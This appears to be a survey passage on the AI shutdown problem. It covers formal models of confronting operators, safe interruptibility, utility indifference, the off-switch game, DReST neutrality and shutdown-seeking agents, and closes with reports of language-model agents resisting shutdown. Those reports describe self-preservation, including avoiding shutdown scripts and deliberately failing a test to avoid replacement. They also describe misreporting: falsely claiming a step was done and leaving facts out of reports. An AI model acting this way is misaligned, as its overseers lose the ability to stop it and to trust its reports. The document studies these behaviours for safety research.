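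*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that it often predicts little. In many situations, no relevant measure of power ranks the agent's options, so the idea can't be used to predict what the agent will do. The prediction is stronger if the agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic problem, which is that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential version of the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

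### The incentive to confront the operators

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers a single agent with a fixed reward of r per step. Its operators shut it down with probability p at each step, and its reward is zero from then on. The agent can instead "confront" them, which always succeeds and removes the risk for good. Doing so costs C, as well as the reward for that step. The two courses have these values:

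Never confront: r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Confront at once: −C + γr/(1 − γ)

Saklakov defines the confrontation incentive as the value of confronting minus the value of never confronting. If r is 1, γ is 0.99 and p is 0.01, never confronting is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − C, so the agent confronts if the cost C is below 48.75. If the operators become warier and raise p to 0.5, the agent confronts at any cost below about 97.

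These results assume that shutdown is worth zero. If the agent receives d per step after shutdown, the value of never confronting becomes

d/(1 − γ) + (r − d)/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The table shows the highest cost at which the agent would confront, with r = 1 and p = 0.01. Where the figure is negative, the agent would not confront even at zero cost.

| γ | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
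| 0.9 | 0.65 | −0.17 | −0.59 | −0.92 | −1 |
| 0.95 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 0.60 | −0.68 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 48.75 | 23.9 | 4.0 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 1,817 | 908 | 454 | 90 | −1 |

When d is 0, making the agent more patient turns a slight reluctance to confront into a willingness to give up as much as 908 in reward to do so. When d is 1, patience makes no difference, because confronting gains nothing and loses one step's reward. But a patient agent is very sensitive to small differences between d and r. It has no incentive to confront once d reaches about 0.98 if γ is 0.99, or about 0.999 if γ is 0.999.

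Negative rewards reverse the incentive here too. If r is −1, d is 0 and γ is 0.99, waiting for shutdown is worth −50.25, while confrontation is worth −99 even without a penalty.

Assuming that an attempt always succeeds also raises the incentive to confront. Suppose a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown, with r at 1, d at 0, γ at 0.99 and p at 0.01. Even if the agent loses only that step's reward by trying, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 51 per cent. Saklakov represents an aligned agent as one for which C is larger than any possible gain, so by definition it never confronts.

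Saklakov also claims that almost all reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, with exceptions that have probability zero, and attributes this result to Turner and colleagues. Their theorem guarantees only a majority within each orbit, which is a much weaker result. In the four-state case, where the theorem applies, a quarter of reward functions favour shutdown. The formula for the confrontation incentive doesn't depend on Saklakov's claim, but its result is only as reliable as the values chosen for r and d.

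## Designs meant to make an agent accept being stopped

Most of the designs below try to make an agent indifferent to being stopped, so that it has no reason to resist its operators or to provoke them into stopping it. They also try to do this without requiring anyone to guess the right value for shutdown in advance. Shutdown-seeking agents are instead deliberately designed to gain from being stopped.

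### Safe interruptibility

The warehouse robot in *Safely Interruptible Agents* earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. Rain cuts short half of its trips outside, so a trip earns only 0.5 on average. Nobody meant to teach the robot to stay inside and sort, but it learns to do so because it treats the interruptions as part of the task.

Orseau and Armstrong therefore make the interruption part of the agent instead of the environment. When someone presses the button, a different policy takes over the agent's actions for a while, and the history looks as if the agent had chosen those actions itself. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

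- I(h) is the probability with which the history h calls for an interruption, for example 1 if the operator has just sent the signal.
- θ is an upper limit on the probability that the agent obeys. It changes over time.
- π_INT is the policy the agent follows when it obeys, such as stopping all motion.

At each step the agent follows the interruption policy π_INT with probability θ × I(h), and its own policy π otherwise. θ caps the chance of interruption and has to rise towards 1, so that interruptions eventually always take effect. It can't always start at 1, because an agent that never gets to act in some situation can't learn what its actions do there. The agent is safely interruptible if π is asymptotically optimal for a world in which nobody interrupts it again, judged along the history that the interruptions actually produced.

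An example with two states shows how an agent can, in effect, learn to avoid being interrupted. In the first state, the agent can take a reward of 0.9 and stay, or take 1 and move to the second state. There it can take another 1, but an interruption forces it to take 0. With γ at 0.5, an uninterrupted agent should collect 1 at every step, which is worth 2. If interruptions succeed at least half of the time, going through the second state is worth at most 1.75, while staying in the first is worth 1.8. An agent that maximises reward with the interruptions included therefore stays in the first state for ever.

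Whether a learning algorithm makes this mistake depends on one term. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimated values Q(s, a) for each state and action. After each step, they move the relevant entry towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

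Suppose the button almost always works in the second state. Q-learning still values the move to that state as if the agent would take the best action next, so its estimate converges to 2. Sarsa uses the forced action instead, so its estimate ends up no higher than about 1.5, and a Sarsa agent chooses the option worth 1.8. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by computing its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action.

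The proof for Q-learning also needs the right amount of exploration. The agent's own policy must explore less and less, yet the interrupted agent must still try every action in every state infinitely often. In one suitable schedule, the agent explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and θ is 1 − 1/√n. Even in a state that always calls for an interruption, the agent then makes an exploratory choice of its own with probability 1/n, which is enough for it to do so infinitely often. The drawback is a button that sometimes fails. It fails one time in ten on the hundredth visit and one time in a hundred on the ten-thousandth. A second schedule sets θ to 1 − 1/log t at step t, and the agent still ignores about 7 per cent of presses after a million steps. (Smaller constants in these formulas make failures rarer but slow the exploration.)

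These theorems assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and they cover only temporary overrides, not a lasting shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an agent that learns in any computable deterministic environment. Since AIXI may stop exploring too early, they adapted an agent by Lattimore and Hutter instead. That agent goes through a list of hypotheses, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history, and explores in random bursts. In the original version, the bursts are so rare that θ could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t), so the agent would still ignore more than a third of presses after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong therefore made the bursts more frequent.

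They left open whether algorithms that adjust the policy directly, known as policy-search or policy-gradient methods, can be made safe in the same way. An experiment by Leike and others in a small grid suggests that the question matters. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed the interruptions, while A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist them. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes this test and adds that safe interruptibility only ensures that training never rewards an agent for avoiding the button. The agent may still learn a goal in training that leads it to resist later.

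Acting as if nobody will interrupt again can also be the wrong behaviour. If a robot's owners stop it every night at 2 a.m., they would like it to put down whatever it is carrying at 1:59, but a safely interruptible robot has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong think that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. The press called *Safely Interruptible Agents* "Google's big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this name misleading, because installing a switch is easy and the difficulty is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

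### Utility indifference

An agent that plans ahead may try to prevent a shutdown it has never experienced, so a design for such an agent has to change what it values. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a guard who holds a detonator and will blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. If the AI cares about the explosion, it has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

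Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyse the idea in a three-step model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The programmers want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when they press the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise maximises U_N.

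The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The agent's behaviour then depends on the value of shutdown, just as an agent's attitude to death depends on the death reward. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability ½. By giving up 1 unit of the value of its work, the agent can either reassure the programmers, which reduces that probability to 0.1, or alarm them, which raises it to 0.9.

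| Value of shutdown | Leave the programmers alone | Reassure them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent refrains from manipulating the programmers only if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. The less value the agent loses by manipulating them, the narrower that range becomes around 10. A designer can't fix the value of shutdown at 10, because the value of normal work changes. If the agent wins a lottery, for example, continuing becomes worth much more than shutdown.

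Utility indifference recalculates the value of shutdown for every first action a. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus the correction

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected from working, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. If work is worth 10 and shutdown 1, the correction is 9. After the lottery win, when work is worth 100, it is 99. The expected utility of every first action is then E[U_N | not pressed, a], whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent won't give up any U_N to change the chance of a press. Once somebody presses the button, the correction is fixed, and the agent maximises U_S by shutting down.

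Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this solution. Both come from an equation that makes the agent behave, before the button matters, exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press it. One fault is that the agent has no reason to make the machines it programs stoppable. If it is writing software for cranes and diggers on a building site, making them stop when someone presses the button takes a little extra work, and the agent has no reason to do any. Even if U_S penalises runaway machinery by a million units, the correction rises by a million to compensate. They think this fault is hard to remove, because maximising U_N before a press conflicts directly with putting any effort into the ability to stop.

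The other fault is that the agent can make its prospects look better by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching it is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected utility given no press rises to 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. Similarly, a gamble that succeeds one time in a million looks as good as a certain success if every failure ends in a press. An agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after each disappointment, so that its programmers press the button. Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might avoid this by reasoning about what a press would cause instead of conditioning on there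 being none, but they leave the details to later work.

They also doubt that anyone could write U_S. A program on a single computer can save its state and switch off the power, but an agent halfway through constructing a building may endanger people if it drops the controls at once. If it has to dismantle everything first, parts of it must keep running for days. They don't favour adding penalties for manipulation either, because the agent would then look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalties don't cover.

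### The off-switch game

The correction makes an agent indifferent to the button, while *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to give it a positive reason to leave the button working. A robot's objective is to maximise a human's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is. It can carry out an action at once, bypassing the human, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Being off has a utility of 0.

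Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the human knows which it is and switches the robot off only when the action is bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The robot therefore waits, and would give up to 0.4 to keep the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

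The robot benefits from waiting because the human's decision carries information about the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off half of the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth 0.1, and acting at once would be better.

A human's decision gives the robot less information if the human sometimes makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 − e. The robot therefore bypasses the human once e exceeds 0.4, and this threshold is lower for a more confident robot.

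| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which it bypasses the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car is more likely than the toddler to choose the right action.

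People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which can give a robot more reason to wait for their decision. In the paper's model of a fallible human, the probability of letting an action of value U go ahead is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable human. Suppose β is 3 and the robot assigns a 60 per cent chance to the action being good. If the action is worth +1 or −1, the human judges it correctly only 58 per cent of the time. Waiting for the human's decision is then worth 0.18 and acting at once is worth 0.2, so the robot acts. If the action is worth +10 or −10, the human is right about 97 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.7 and acting 2, so the robot waits.

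If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

π′(U) is the rate at which the human becomes more willing to let the action go ahead as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from an informative human, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a matching conclusion in a model where the robot estimates the human's utilities from a signal. In that model, a robot that has no uncertainty disables its switch if the human is imperfectly rational.

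Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it would then propose poor actions. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot could get the same information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide what to do.

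Even a perfectly rational human may know less than the robot. Suppose a test report only the robot can read shows that its action is worth +1, while the human, judging by other evidence, would switch it off. Acting is then worth 1, and waiting for the human's decision is worth 0. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that a robot with private information sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play. More communication never lowers the pair's expected payoff, but a limited channel can make the robot defer less often. In these cases avoiding shutdown serves the human's interests. But a robot with a faulty estimate of those interests would do the same, and the human couldn't tell the two apart.

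Setting the value of being off to zero needs the same care as setting a death reward to zero. If a designer adds 1.5 to the value of the action in both cases and leaves being off at 0, acting is worth 1.7. Waiting is worth only 1.5 if the robot expects the human to go on rejecting the bad action, so the robot bypasses the switch. A year before the game appeared, Soares and colleagues raised the more general objection that an agent's uncertainty helps only if the agent is trying to answer the right question. In their example, programmers tell an uncertain agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by showing dissatisfaction. The agent may carefully investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

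### Preferences only between lives of equal length

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that a wide class of agents will interfere with a shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the theorem as applying to agents that have consistent preferences, plan ahead and don't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent tries to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen without one, and tries to cause a press if it prefers what would follow.

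Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one complete course the agent's life could take, up to its shutdown. Such an agent has no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown. Suppose it can write a report that scores 5 or 3 before an early shutdown, or 9 or 7 before a late one. It should always choose 5 over 3 and 9 over 7, but choose at random between an early 5 and a late 9. It should also choose at random if offered only an early 3 and a late 9. Ordinary indifference would mean valuing both early reports exactly as much as the late 9, and therefore valuing 5 and 3 equally. This agent prefers 5 to 3, so no single utility function can describe its preferences.

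A real agent rarely knows how long it will last, so it chooses between gambles over different lengths. Thornley argues that a POST agent will also be neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another. If one option is better than a second at some length and no worse at any other, a neutral agent chooses the first, even if the two options give different chances of each length. Resisting shutdown usually takes effort that the agent could have spent on its task. A neutral agent therefore doesn't resist, because it would do a little worse at every length if it did.

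Thornley and colleagues consider the worry that an agent trained to choose at random between long and short lives would also choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. They reply that resisting would be like tossing a coin to settle a choice and then paying someone to bias the coin, and they expect most training to teach an agent not to waste effort this way. The reply holds only if the agent must give something up to resist shutdown, which Thornley and colleagues list as an assumption. If an agent can prolong its life without giving anything up, neutrality between long and short lives doesn't stop it from doing so.

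To train such an agent, they run it many times in the same small world and reduce the reward for lengths it has chosen often. They call this method DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. On run i of a series, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a number below 1. Suppose that λ is 0.9 and that eight of the first ten runs were long and two short. On the next run, the factor in front of c/m is 0.73 for a long run and 1.37 for a short one. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as it can in either case, and Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy does this.

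In the main grid used to test DReST agents, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 3 in a long run. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if both lengths are equally likely and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. After 131,072 runs, agents trained with the usual reward had a neutrality of 0.199 and a usefulness of 0.936. DReST agents had a neutrality of 0.995 and a usefulness of 0.900, and needed about as many runs to learn.

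Dividing by m equalises the rewards for the two lengths, but a designer may not know m for a complicated task. In tests without this division, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as the value of one coin varied from a tenth to ten times that of the other. That is a fairly weak standard, since an agent that picks the same length 89 per cent of the time meets it.

Later tests used neural networks. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents in many grids and tested them in new ones. Agents trained with DReST reached a neutrality of about 0.75, compared with 0 for agents trained with the usual reward. They were also 11 to 17 per cent more useful in the new grids, but less useful in the training grids. The researchers also fine-tuned language models, but in October 2026 they found that the order of the options had partly caused their first results, and they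 reran those experiments.

The corrected *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers four open-weight models, trained on 2,048 written choices like the one between an early and a late report. On new tasks, neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning, and usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower-scoring work to influence when they were shut down. In one prompt, a model has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown with a legal brief that scores 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one with a brief that scores 9. It can raise the chance of the late shutdown to 75 per cent, but the briefs would then score only 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent should still decline. DReST lowered the share of answers that made this kind of trade by 5 to 20 percentage points, and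 by 17 to 27 points when the expected gain was small. The models had not trained on uncertain shutdown times, so this is some evidence that the behaviour generalises. However, they were only choosing between written options and had no tools they could have used to resist shutdown.

The legal brief also shows a drawback of the design. A lawyer who wanted the best brief on average would tell the model to take the action. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a "safety tax" and objects that it is high for neutral agents. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short life or two in a longer one. An ordinary agent extends its life and gets two, while a neutral agent gets 1.5 on average. If the longer life offers 100 coins, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the neutral agent averages 50.5. Both agents still have a usefulness of 1, because the measure compares an agent only with others that live equally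 long. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because rewarding total coins would teach agents to prefer longer lives.

Thorstad also doubts that agents need to be made neutral. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent does when nobody has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to comply whatever it would otherwise prefer. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. This argument is close to that of the off-switch game and has the same weakness, because it applies only to agents that care about what people want. Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a backup for agents that have learned the wrong goals.

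### Agents that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson propose giving the agent shutdown as its final goal, an idea related to Martin and colleagues' death-seeking safeguard. If the agent can reach its own off button, it presses it and does nothing else, so its owners keep the button out of reach. The agent works for them because they will switch it off in return. If the agent ever becomes able to escape their control, Goldstein and Robinson expect it to use that ability to shut itself down.

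Soares and colleagues had already identified the main danger, which is that an agent that wants its programmers to press a button may deliberately do harm to make them press it. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent does its job and its owners switch it off after 20 steps, its value at the start is 0.12. If a dangerous act would make them press the button within two steps with probability 0.9, the act is worth 0.73 even if it brings the agent no other reward. The owners could remove this incentive by promising never to press the button within 30 steps of bad behaviour, but then they couldn't use it in an emergency.

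Goldstein and Robinson argue that this objection is less serious than it looks. Thornley and colleagues still list it against the design, along with the harm an agent might do to stop anyone from switching it back on. A promise by the owners can help only if the agent believes it, and the agent has a strong reason to test whether they would keep it.

### Self-preservation in language-model agents

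Researchers have started to test whether language models that use tools resist shutdown. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced that rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may account for much of the effect.

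A later and larger benchmark, *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026), defines self-preservation as acting to prevent, delay or reverse one's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated human raises a problem, the agent discovers from its tools that solving it would leave the agent worse off, and the human leaves the decision to the agent. For instance, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to report a fault in its own dose checks. A language model rates the agent's resistance from 0 to 3, and fixed rules check the record of tool calls for the required step. The model's ratings agreed well with those of human raters.

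Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models from six developers over 6,944 episodes and found self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of episodes. In 70 per cent of those, the step the human needed never happened. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest, 64 per cent. Models from the same developer could differ greatly. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 was among the lowest. Requests to give up access or computing power triggered self-preservation most often, at 69 per cent, and requests to accept shutdown ranked near the middle.

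Auditors who read only the conversation would miss much of this self-preservation. In 35 per cent of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9 per cent it falsely said it had. In 13 per cent, it called the right tool but altered what it submitted, for example by leaving facts out of a report.

The researchers wrote variants of 12 of the scenarios, each changing one feature. The table shows how often self-preservation blocked the required step in these variants. In the original versions, it did so 24 per cent of the time.

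| Change to the scenario | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The agent faces restriction instead of permanent deletion | −12 |
| Someone or something else will reliably cover its work | −8 |
| The step happens by default unless the agent stops it | −8 |
| A better successor is available | −5 (not significant) |
| An outside reviewer will see what the agent did | −4 (not significant) |

The formal models predict the first two results. An agent loses less if it is restricted than if it is deleted, and an agent that cares about its task has less reason to keep running if the work will get done anyway. The reasons the agents gave also fit the models. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which they resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12 per cent.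 When the work would get done anyway, resistance citing the task roughly halved, and resistance citing the agent's own fate didn't change.

Pairs of scenarios that differed only in who stood to lose give further support. An agent deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no consequences. But when agents had to decide which services to spare from a cost cut, they wrongly protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves (64 per cent against 51), which doesn't fit a drive to survive. A coding agent asked to delete itself resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, and in 54 per cent when its memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Some of what the benchmark counts as self-preservation is therefore concern for the task or for other people, which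 fits Omohundro's argument that staying on is useful for many goals.

Other results are harder to explain with these formal models. If an agent only compares the values of outcomes, a better successor should make it more willing to leave, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The theorem about most reward functions also doesn't predict that one language model will resist sixteen times as often as another. Nobody has measured what a language model gains by continuing or loses by stopping, or shown that it maximises any fixed quantity, so the benchmark can test the direction of an effect but not its predicted size.

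What happens by default matters for Thornley's proposal. In the original scenarios, an agent resists by not calling a tool, so it gives up nothing by resisting. Neutrality rules out resistance only when the agent must give something up to resist, so it offers no protection in those scenarios. When the step happened by default, agents objected more often but blocked it less, because blocking it took a deliberate act.

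One limit of the scenarios is that the simulated human says nothing after handing over the decision, whereas a real one might repeat the request. Two of the three models whose reasoning the researchers could read described almost every episode as a test, yet still resisted in 29 and 48 per cent of episodes. The benchmark also defines good behaviour differently from the off-switch game, in which an uncertain robot is meant to propose an action and wait. In 43 per cent of the cases counted against Claude Haiku 5.5, the agent handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues score this as delay because the human had already delegated the choice, but they acknowledge that deferring can be reasonable.
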